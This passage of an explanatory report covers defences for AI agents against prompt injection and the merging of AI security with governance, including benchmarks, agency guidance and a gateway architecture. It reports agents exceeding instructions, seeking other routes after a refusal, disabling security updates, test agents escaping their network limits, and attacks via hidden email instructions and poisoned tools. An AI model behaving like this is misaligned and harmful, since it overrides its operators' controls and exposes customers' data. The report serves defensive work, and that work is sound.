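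The headline result, that the system retained 57% of the undefended agent's performance with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On a single attempt, the figure was only 28%. The CaMeL version also used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and a FIDES version used almost 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

Some of the lost flexibility comes from design details that developers can change. For example, CaMeL does not let its programs define their own functions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) avoids this limit by having agents write in Scala, whose compiler can check before the program runs that code handling secret data cannot write files or contact the network. Flexibility also depends on the choice of rules. FORGE lost many tasks with label-based rules taken from FIDES, while Palumbo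 and colleagues lost far fewer with their own rules.

The best evidence for the pessimistic view is *AgentDyn*, a benchmark on which CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes defences that stick to a plan look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require such a change. They take seven steps on average and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first.

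| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT (GPT-4o) | 30% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (a specially trained model) | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models that Li and colleagues tried. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve changes to it, which recovers some of the lost work. According to *ToolFence* (2026), IPIGuard allows limited changes to its plan but does not reliably check the inputs of a call it has already permitted. AttriGuard replays each proposed call with less influence from untrusted text to see whether the agent would still make it. This reduces task completion only slightly, but it takes extra time and may misjudge legitimate actions in long jobs.

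A score of zero on tasks chosen because they defeat fixed plans does not show how many of a company's own tasks would defeat them. Even in AgentDojo, the number depends on the definition. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls and final answer works for all possible data, and they classify about 20 of the 97 tasks this way, not six. Most of the additional tasks are probably ones like "if an email requests a meeting, add it to the calendar", where the right action depends on the email but a program with one branch can handle it.

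So where developers can list the possible next steps, the loss of usefulness is largely an engineering problem and should keep shrinking. The loss is unavoidable where the right step appears only in untrusted text and nobody anticipated it, because an agent that takes such a step lets the text determine its action. Adding branches to the program doesn't fully solve this, because ten yes-or-no questions about an email can select among 1,024 paths, and the sender influences every answer.

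Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. That seems right for most support tickets. For example, if export faults sometimes come from a setting in the account of a customer's parent company, engineers can add a branch that checks the parent account whenever the database lists one, so the email doesn't affect which account the agent opens.

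A request to send an invoice to a new accountant is different, because the address exists only in the email. A better planner can handle the address more carefully, but it can't find out whether the address is genuine. Someone has to vouch for it. The customer could do this by logging in and adding the accountant to the account.

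## Why are security and governance being merged into one program?

Before the support agent can send an invoice to a customer's new accountant, someone must decide that a login is enough proof of the customer's wishes, and someone must make the email tool refuse any address that isn't on the account. Governance staff usually do the first and engineers the second. Some software vendors and industry analysts argue that the two groups should work as one program.

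Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, so approval before launch can't settle what it will do.
2. The company therefore has to apply its rules to each action.
3. The software that applies the rules records every decision, and those records are the evidence that governance staff need.

### What approval before launch can settle

The first step holds for an agent's behavior, but a launch review can still limit the actions available to it. If the agent's token for the code host doesn't permit code changes, no email can make the agent change code. An agent restricted to a short list of fixed actions is even easier to review, because reviewers can examine every action in advance.

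A launch review is not enough if the conditions it relied on later change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate this with an invented scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

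In the other scenario, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its support-ticket agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier and calls account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

### Which rules software can enforce

To avoid such stale decisions, the agencies recommend a central policy decision point, which approves or denies each action an agent requests. This works well for a rule like "never send one customer's record to another", because software can compare the record's owner with the recipient.

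It suits fairness much less well. Suppose the company lets the support agent grant small refunds. For similar complaints, the agent grants them to 60% of customers who write fluent English and 40% of those who don't. Each refund is within the agent's limit, so the policy decision point allows them all. The pattern appears only if somebody thinks to compare hundreds of cases.

Software also can't enforce a vague rule. Before an engineer can build a check for "use customer data responsibly", the company has to turn it into a list of permitted fields, recipients and purposes. Writing that list takes both legal and technical knowledge, which is probably the best reason for the two groups to work closely together.

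### What enforcement records prove

A good enforcement record shows which call the agent requested, which rule applied and whether the call went ahead. An auditor can learn far more from this than from a signed policy. Forrester makes the same point in *The Expanding Universe Of GRC For AI* (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance): "If you can't show governance in action, it doesn't exist." Forrester sells research to security and risk managers and promotes its own framework for agent safeguards, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

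Forrester also wants audit records to explain why an agent acted, including its reasoning. That reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, as the UK AI Security Institute found when Claude Mythos 5 described its real target as a simulated character. A list of what the agent had read before each tool call would be more reliable.

Records cover only the actions that pass through an enforcement point, so they miss anything an agent does by another route. They show that the company applied a rule, but not that the rule was a good one. The agencies add that agent logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important entries hard to find. They advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

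So the argument makes a good case for shared rules and shared records. It doesn't establish that one department should own both.

### Two failures of separation

When security and governance teams work separately, a written rule can end up with no technical enforcement. Governance staff might write that the support agent must never disclose one customer's data to another, and add the rule to the risk register. If nobody tells the engineers, the agent may still have a token that opens every customer's record and an email tool that accepts any address. The register will list the risk as controlled until the first leak. OpenAI similarly intended to keep its test agents off the internet, but the package service gave them a way out.

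The opposite failure is a technical permission that nobody approved. For example, an engineer fixing a fault might give the agent's database token temporary write access and forget to remove it. The database would then accept changes from the agent, while the governance team's inventory would still list the agent as read-only. The scheduling component in the agencies' scenario is another example.

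Running security and governance separately can also lead a company to block work it has approved. For example, an engineer may set a strict rule for outgoing email without knowing that the company approved the agent specifically to reply to customers.

All of these are mismatches between what the company approved and what its systems allow. Someone in any department could find them by regularly comparing the two.

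### The six agencies' guidance

On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

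| Risk category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A compromised tool gives an attacker the procurement agent's rights |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at the start | The ticket-handling agent relies on old permission decisions |
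| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misunderstands its goal, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's invented results, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents jointly make a wrong payment, and their logs are fragmented |

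The accountability category most clearly needs both groups. Engineers can join the fragmented logs, but they can't settle who is legally accountable and who owns each risk, which the agencies also want policies to define.

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security through their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that an AI system is an IT system. It runs on ordinary software and hardware, communicates over networks and faces many of the same threats, so proven methods such as access management and incident response still apply. They acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer well to agents.

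The agencies want AI security to become part of cyber security, which mostly joins one technical field to another. They describe governance as a set of duties but don't specify which department should carry them out, so it would be a stretch to cite their guidance as support for merging departments.

The guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The support agent breaks these rules because it can read every customer's payment history. To comply, the company could disconnect the agent from the database and have it sort incoming mail and draft replies for staff, who would add the account details. The agencies also suggest asking, where possible, whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

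They don't expect the limit to last forever. It reflects the current state of security methods, tests and standards, and until these mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment above efficiency. They seem to expect some organisations to exceed the limit anyway, because they include advice on human approval for system resets and for deleting critical records, neither of which is a low-risk task.

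### NIST's overlays are still missing

NIST also holds that AI needs adapted security controls rather than a new discipline. In *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), it told participants that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any software. NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) likewise organizes its AI advice under the outcomes of the existing NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

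The planned overlays for SP 800-53 would apply this idea to specific controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent overlay for systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent overlay for several such agents that coordinate their actions. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026 under the order announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

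Neither agent overlay had a public draft at the time of the renaming. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. The agency planned to put both agent overlays in the last of five volumes and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In May, a NIST manager expected the agent draft in late summer or early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

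On November 9, NIST (2026) released a related draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. Comments are due by December 18. The draft should give governance staff and engineers a common vocabulary, but it isn't an overlay, so a company still has to decide how each SP 800-53 control applies to an agent.

The January outline shows what the overlays will probably look like. Each entry would name a control, state whether NIST's standard set for moderate-risk systems already includes it, and explain how to adapt it. The outline proposes controls against data theft alongside others for consent and for tagging personal data, so security and governance teams would both work from the same document. It also assumes the organisation already runs a cyber security programme and has the moderate set in place. A company that lacks ordinary access control and logging would have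 to put them in place first.

### Frameworks in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly. The framework covers both governance and engineering, but assigns different duties to senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users.

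On June 4, 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, announced an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard (DTA, 2026). The addendum covers governance, system design, memory, evaluation and human oversight, and requires that authorised staff be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene and stop it. It complements a separate policy on responsible use, so the government has linked its technical rules and its policy without combining them.

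The addendum is hard to reconcile with the limit that Australia's cyber agency had helped to set five weeks earlier. A DTA executive said agents might collect the information staff need to approve applications for services. These applications often contain personal data, so the task is unlikely to count as non-sensitive. An Australian department would therefore have to choose between the two documents unless its application process is unusually low-risk. Security staff shouldn't make that choice alone, because it depends on how much the service would benefit the public.

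### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires a policy, defined responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and an assessment of how each AI system could affect people and society. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a management process, but it doesn't show that a particular agent would resist a malicious email.

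ISO 42001 has the same overall structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company can run one audit schedule and one system for correcting faults under both. But Forrester lists adopting ISO 42001 among the projects that companies often start in isolation and never connect to their security operations.

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that answers questions about software faults would probably not be high-risk.

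| Subject | Duty for high-risk systems | Work for governance staff | Work for engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system must record events automatically, and organisations that use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months | Set the retention period and decide who may read the logs | Generate, store and protect the logs |
| Human oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Appoint people with the competence and authority to do so | Build the display and the stop control |
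| Cybersecurity | The system must resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses | Decide how much remaining risk is acceptable | Build and test the defences |

Every row needs both groups, which helps explain why vendors cite this law so often. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the law's postponed application dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that wants to join its two programmes mainly for the AI Act therefore has some time.

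### IBM's early commercial version

In 2025, IBM connected two of its products to bring security and governance together. Guardium AI Security searches a company for AI systems, including unapproved ones, and tests them for weaknesses. The other product, watsonx.governance, keeps an inventory of AI systems and checks them against laws and standards.

IBM staff say in TechChannel's *Keeping Agentic AI in Line Through Integration of Governance and Security* that when Guardium detects a new or unusual use of AI, it can automatically trigger IBM's governance product. That product adds the system to the inventory, links it to a business use and helps assess whether it should be running.

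This is a sensible remedy for systems that nobody approved. But it only passes information from security to governance, and an inventory entry doesn't block anything. To enforce written rules, the company would also have to put the rules governance approves into software that can refuse a call. The account comes from two IBM employees and a supportive market analyst, and includes no figures on incidents before and after the change. One of the employees, Vishal Kamat, talks about security staff sharing the inventory "with your governance team", so even in IBM's pitch the customer keeps two teams.

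### Who owns AI risk?

Articles that promote integration often claim that nobody in the typical company is in charge of AI risk. Forrester describes a vacuum in which everyone thinks someone else is accountable. Its analyst bases this on weekly conversations with security and risk leaders, whose jobs give them a reason to worry about the problem. The impression is plausible, but Forrester doesn't estimate what percentage of companies it applies to.

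McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024 and published the results in March 2025 as *The State of AI*. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said that the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance and 17% said that the board was. On average, respondents reported that two leaders were in charge. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the survey largely predates the spread of agents. It also measured who oversees governance, not who must act when an agent sends a customer's payment history to a stranger.

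Two leaders who share responsibility may be cooperating well or leaving a gap between them, and the survey can't show which. A company can learn more by separately asking the head of support, the security chief and the legal department who is allowed to switch the support agent off.

Other figures in this debate concern different subjects. Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* reports that over 80% of 200 executives in a McKinsey study were already running pilots of agents, which is about adoption. It also repeats a Gartner forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. The white paper's sponsors include Diligent, which sells governance software, and a law firm.

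### The case against one department

AI governance covers much more than security. One of the two examples in NIST's January outline is a system that reads job applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and automates the first round of screening. NIST designed the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so an employer could apply every control to this system correctly and still reject good applicants unfairly.

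Purpose raises a similar problem. Customers gave the software company their payment history so that it could bill them. If the marketing department asks the support agent to use that history to pick customers for a sales campaign, the agent might need no new permissions. The database, tokens and logs would all look normal, and the company's privacy lawyers would have to decide whether this use is lawful.

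The Governance Institute of Australia suggests that directors ask how they could demonstrate that an agent's actions were "reasonable, lawful, and aligned with organisational intent". Security logs help because they record what the agent did. But judging whether those actions were reasonable means considering customers, workers and the public, and security training does little to prepare people for that.

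Reviewers also need some independence from the people whose work they review. If one manager both launches the support agent and approves its safeguards, a delay hurts that manager immediately, whereas a leak may never happen. Schneider and colleagues worried about the same incentive when they proposed that a central team audit the policies tool developers write for themselves.

In Europe, the law already prevents companies from merging some security and governance roles. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection officer must not take instructions on how to do the job or hold another role that creates a conflict of interest. European regulators' guidance lists head of IT as a role that may conflict, so a company that must have a data protection officer can't simply make its technology chief responsible for everything.

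The last objection is that a security chief can revoke the agent's tokens within minutes but usually has no authority to decide whether the company should offer automated refunds or stop answering customers at night. If the company puts governance under the security chief without granting that authority, staff will still have to ask the head of support, and the merger will have added a step.

Those who favour integration reasonably reply that one failure can be a security incident, a legal problem and a customer complaint at the same time, as Forrester points out, and that separate teams may each wait for another to act. Under the GDPR, a company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The lawyers who write that notice need to know whose records the agent opened, and only the engineers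 can tell them. Both teams therefore need quick access to the same facts, but a company can arrange that without changing who reports to whom.

### Sharing records without merging departments

A company can therefore share its inventory, rules and evidence while leaving different people to make the decisions.

| Matter | What both groups share | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One list of agents with their tools, permissions and owners | Governance staff on what is approved, engineers on what is running |
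| Rules | One version of each rule, in plain language and in code | Governance staff on its meaning, engineers on how the code applies it |
| Evidence | Records that both can read and neither can alter | An auditor who reports to neither group |
| Use of the agent | Results of security tests and legal reviews | The business owner, such as the head of support |

Large organisations already handle other technology risks in a comparable way. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, explains how individual parts of an organisation can feed their technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole. Senior leaders get a combined view, and the people closest to each system still maintain its register.

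The shared rules matter because analysts may need them to recognise an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The logs show that the support agent opened a second customer's account, but the analyst also needs the policy, and sometimes a colleague who can explain what it was meant to cover, to know whether that was a control incident.

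### Does integration reduce incidents?

The claim that merging AI governance with security prevents harm is plausible, but no published study appears to have compared incidents in organisations that merged them with incidents in organisations that kept them separate. The agencies base their guidance on expert judgement, while IBM and Forrester rely on arguments and experience.

It would be difficult to test fairly whether a joint program makes a company safer. A company with one would probably detect more incidents, so its incident count could rise even as it became safer. Companies that can afford such a program are also likely to have better security in general.

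The Hugging Face case offers some indirect evidence for merging the two. If the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had understood the warning from late May, they might have stopped the tests sooner. But the information did not get from the staff who saw the warning to the leaders who needed it, even though they all worked at the same company, so reorganising might not have helped.

Before changing anything, a company could use its own records, without waiting for a study, to count how many of its agents hold permissions that nobody approved and how many of its written rules have no working check, and to measure how long it takes to correct each mismatch. It could then share the inventory and rules between the security and governance groups, repeat the measurements six months later, and decide whether a merger would add anything.

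## What does an integrated control architecture look like?

An integrated control architecture uses software to check each of an agent's actions against the company's approved rules, and keeps the records where governance staff and engineers can both use them. A sensible design for the support agent would combine measures that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend with parts from 2026 products and research systems.

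### The components and how they connect

The host sends every tool call the model proposes to a tool gateway, which is the enforcement point. The gateway holds the call while the policy decision point checks it against the company's rules, then forwards it to the platform or rejects it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a version check just before forwarding, so that a permission based on outdated information doesn't take effect.

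The other components supply facts for these decisions or limit the damage from a wrong one:

- The registry lists the approved agents and tools, with each one's version, owner and data sensitivity, and a way to undo what each tool does.
- The identity service issues short-lived tokens for one task, using token exchange where a platform supports it.
- The session state records what the agent has read and done so far on the current ticket.
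- The sandbox isolates the agent, so that its only connections lead to the language model and the gateway.
- The approval service holds a call until a named person has decided on it.
- The chain-wide log stores every request, decision and result under one ticket number.
- The stop controls block new calls, revoke tokens and start the work of undoing what the agent did.

A registry is useful only while it matches the agents that are running. The agencies advise comparing the two regularly and refusing access to any agent or key the registry doesn't list.

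The gateway can also limit which tools the model reads about. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that show the model every connected tool with three that make it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded 47% of the time when the model saw every tool and 31% when it had to search, while task completion hardly changed (87% and 85%). Almost all the difference came from malicious tools. Attacks hidden in the content that tools return, such as a customer's email, worked about equally well with either design.

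The decision point needs the session state because the same call can be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent has already done. In an example from Microsoft, a chat token is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary software, rather than the model, has to keep the session state because a hijacked model could leave out whatever the attacker wants to hide.

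There is a good argument for a single decision point. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a firewall, an identity provider, a device check and a data classification check may each rule on the same action with only part of the context, and leave four separate records. It proposes a single decision that the other systems enforce, with a single record of the result. But one wrong rule would then apply everywhere, so each platform should also keep its own permission checks.

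### An ordinary fault report

Suppose a customer named Omar emails the company to say that his exports have failed since Tuesday.

1. The mail system gives the message a ticket number and sends Omar a link. He logs in and picks "report a fault" from a menu. The log records the ticket number, his account and the time of the login.
2. The gateway checks that the registry lists this version of the agent and of each tool. The decision point then checks the tools as a set. Company rules normally forbid combining customer records with outgoing email, so it looks for a current exception that covers replies to fault reports. The log records all the versions and the number of the exception.
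3. The identity service issues tokens that let the agent read this email and Omar's record, create one issue, post one chat message and send one reply to his address, all within ten minutes. The gateway keeps the tokens, so the model never has them. The log records their scopes and expiry times.
4. The gateway fetches the email and marks the session as having read untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools, as in CaMeL and FIDES, extracts a description of the fault. The log records the email's identifier and the new label.
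5. The agent requests Omar's record. The decision point confirms that the account matches the ticket, and the gateway returns only the product version. The session's label rises to Confidential. The log records the account, the field and the rule that allowed the lookup.
6. The agent requests a new issue. Ordinary code fills a template with the fault description and the product version, and the decision point checks that the issue is going to the right repository. The template marks the description as a customer's words, so that a coding agent can treat it as untrusted later. The log records the text and the issue number that the code host returns.
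7. The agent posts the link in the engineers' channel. The decision point checks the channel, and the log records the message's identifier.
8. The agent requests a reply. The decision point checks that the recipient is the address on Omar's account, that the exception is still valid and that the agent has not already replied. Code puts the issue number into a second template. The log records the recipient, the fields sent and the exception.
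9. The gateway ends the session, revokes the tokens and deletes the agent's context. The log records the time, along with any token that a platform failed to revoke.

Nobody has to approve these steps individually, because the company approved this type of request in advance. The checks also take little time. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured a median of 40 to 92 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, depending on where the enforcement point sat. The checks would therefore add less than half a second to the five tool calls in Omar's ticket.

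### The same email with a hidden instruction

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to look up another customer and send that customer's payment history to an outside address. If the sender can't log in to an account, the ticket has no account attached and the agent can't open any record, but an attacker who is also a customer would get past this check.

In most cases the attack would end at the quarantined model, which can at most falsify the fault description.

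A poisoned tool description might still mislead the planning model into proposing the lookup. The decision point would reject it because the requested account doesn't match the ticket. Even if that rule contained a mistake, the database would deny the request because the token covers only one customer's record. The decision point and the token's limits would also block an email to the outside address, and the sandbox has no direct route to the internet.

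The gateway should suspend the session after the rejected lookup and alert an analyst, who can find the whole attempt under one ticket number. This is less convenient than letting the agent continue, but *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents try to find alternative paths after a refusal.

A false fault report would still get through. Someone who has stolen Omar's password could also ask about Omar's account and pass every check, because the system cannot distinguish the thief from Omar.

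### Linking requirements to evidence

Governance staff need to know which control carries out each of their requirements, and engineers need to know what proof an auditor will accept. The company can put both in one table. For the support agent it might look like this:

| Requirement | Technical control | Evidence | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved agents and tools run | Registry check at the start of each session | Versions used, and refused sessions | AI governance lead | Start an unlisted agent |
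| No customer sees another's data | Account match, and a token for one record | Account on the ticket and in each lookup | Privacy officer | Request a second account |
| Replies contain only approved fields | Release rule and fixed template | Fields and recipient of every reply | Privacy officer | Search replies for marked test data |
| Untrusted text can't choose a tool | Quarantined model and a set plan for each request type | Plan and labels for each session | Security architect | Send emails with hidden instructions |
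| All actions pass through the gateway | Sandbox without other connections or credentials | Network log kept outside the sandbox | Platform engineer | Attempt a direct connection |
| A person approves high-impact actions | Approval service holds the call | What the reviewer saw and decided | Head of support | Insert a request that staff should refuse |
| Staff can trace every action | Log entry saved before the decision takes effect | Log entries matched to platform records | Head of security operations | Reconstruct a random ticket |
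| Staff can stop the agent quickly | Kill switch and token revocation | Time of the order and of the last accepted call | Incident manager | Run a timed drill |

Each row has a single owner, even if several teams do the work, because somebody has to act when its test fails. An internal auditor who owns none of the rows should repeat a sample of the tests.

### Who may grant exceptions?

The owner of a requirement should decide on exceptions to it. Neither the person who requests an exception nor the engineer who implements it should grant it. The agencies add that agents should never change their own privileges, and that any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

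The expiry time should depend on what the exception is for. These are plausible settings for the support agent:

| Exception | Who grants it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to fault reports may use approved account fields | Privacy officer | After 90 days, unless renewed |
| One invoice may go to a new address | A support supervisor trained for this | When the ticket closes |
| Engineers may use a wider database token during an outage | Incident manager | After 24 hours, with a review the next working day |

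The decision point has to enforce these dates itself. If expiry only triggers a reminder, the wider database token will probably stay valid after the outage ends. The privacy officer needs a warning a couple of weeks before the agent's permission to reply to fault reports expires, or the agent will suddenly stop answering customers and support staff won't know why.

A long list of one-off exceptions usually means a rule is wrong. If supervisors approve 40 new invoice addresses a week, the company should build a page where customers can add an accountant themselves.

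### Actions that don't pass through the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. If an agent also has a shell, it may be able to change files or contact another service without going through the gateway.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action. A basic gateway reliably checks one of them, and a gateway that also handles tools on the agent's own machine checks three. For five of the 15, the only control that works is one built into the kernel, the core of the operating system.

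Kernel controls can in principle cover 13 of the routes, but they work with file names and network addresses and have no information about which tool or session is involved. The kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested missed eight of 15 test actions, including all seven tool calls. They tested only four of the routes, so most of their conclusions come from analysing the designs.

The company should remove the support agent's shell because the agent doesn't need one. A coding agent usually needs a shell, so it should run in a sandbox with strict network limits. It also needs monitoring at several levels, because a second gateway would miss the same actions as the first.

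Several enforcement points can share one decision point, but they may not all be able to apply the same rule. Shaw sent identical test cases through four enforcement points in a system he built. They agreed wherever he could compare them, except that one failed to consult the decision point for a few unusual inputs. But they received different information. A wrapper in the agent's own code got a tool's inputs but no network destination, so a rule about destinations would do nothing there. A network proxy got the destination but not the tool's definition.

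The company must also choose what happens when the decision point is unavailable. By default, Shaw's system lets the call proceed and raises an alert. The support agent should stop instead, because a late reply does less harm than an unchecked one.

### Keeping one complete log

The four platforms will keep writing their own logs, each with its own identifiers. If a platform accepts extra information, the gateway can attach the ticket number to the call. Otherwise, the gateway can record the platform's message or issue number next to the ticket number. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agent access to tools, goes further by giving each audit entry identifiers for the application, the key, the actor, the draft and the execution.

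Many audit systems use a hash chain, in which every entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. A hash chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a decision point that saves each decision before it answers. Over 70 runs with crashes, full disks and other faults, and about 156,000 requests, every decision a client received was in the log. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes now lost seven decisions over five runs, and the chain still passed its integrity check because the remaining entries were intact.

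The log can also contain actions that never happened. In the main runs, 287 requests had an entry but got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't treat an "allow" entry as proof that the agent filed an issue, and the issue number from the code host is better proof.

Saving every decision first slows the system down, though not enough to matter for most support desks. One organisation's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. At five tool calls per ticket, that is about 42,000 tickets an hour.

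A log also can't help stop an attack unless a person or program is monitoring the right activity. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system a leading AI laboratory used to monitor its own agents.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The company can't recall an email sent by mistake. It can close an issue opened by mistake, but copies may remain in people's inboxes because code hosts often email new issues to everyone who follows a repository. To clean up after a chain, staff need to know everywhere the data went, which is another reason to log the whole chain.

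Undoing an action can also do damage. If an agent corrupts some customer records and engineers restore last night's backup, they lose every legitimate change made since. The registry entry for each tool should therefore cover how to reverse the tool's effects, how long that takes and what else the reversal might affect.

If an action can't be undone, the company needs time to stop it before it takes effect. The gateway could hold outgoing replies for five minutes, so that the kill switch also cancels any that haven't been sent. A delete tool could hide a record for 30 days before erasing it. *OpenPort Protocol* includes drafts that an administrator can approve or reject. The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

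### When people approve without reading

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which weakens human approval as a safeguard for irreversible actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

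Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

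Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agents run longer without interruption. The testers also had nothing to lose in somebody else's test environment, so staff protecting their own customers might do better. Still, 13.6% is so low that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers are careful without testing them.

A classifier does not fully replace human review. In a test that Anthropic described earlier, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

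Having users write permission rules in advance may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of 140 rules settled a decision beforehand, and the other 114 left it to a later prompt. Under these rules, agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them.

The most promising remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Asking people to approve whole plans may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though many of them may simply want a different approach.

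Reviewers also need to know what an action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports examined for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

If Omar asks the agent to send an invoice to an accountant who isn't on his account, the approval service should show the supervisor the address, the invoice and a warning that the email can't be recalled once sent. These details should come from the gateway, not the agent. The approval should cover only that email. As the agencies recommend, system designers should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

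The company can test whether approval works by occasionally inserting fake requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. If supervisors approve most of the fakes, the approval step is mainly creating records and stops few bad requests.

### Three approaches available in 2026

Cloud providers mostly put their controls in a gateway. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, made policy checks for its AgentCore gateway generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that security and compliance staff can set rules for tools and their inputs without changing the agent's code. According to AWS, once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks anything the rules don't permit, but it covers only the traffic routed through it.

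Google offers a gateway together with a registry and agent identities, all of which became generally available in July (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*). The tools can run on other companies' systems, and the gateway checks the agent's identity against its permissions (Google, *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*).

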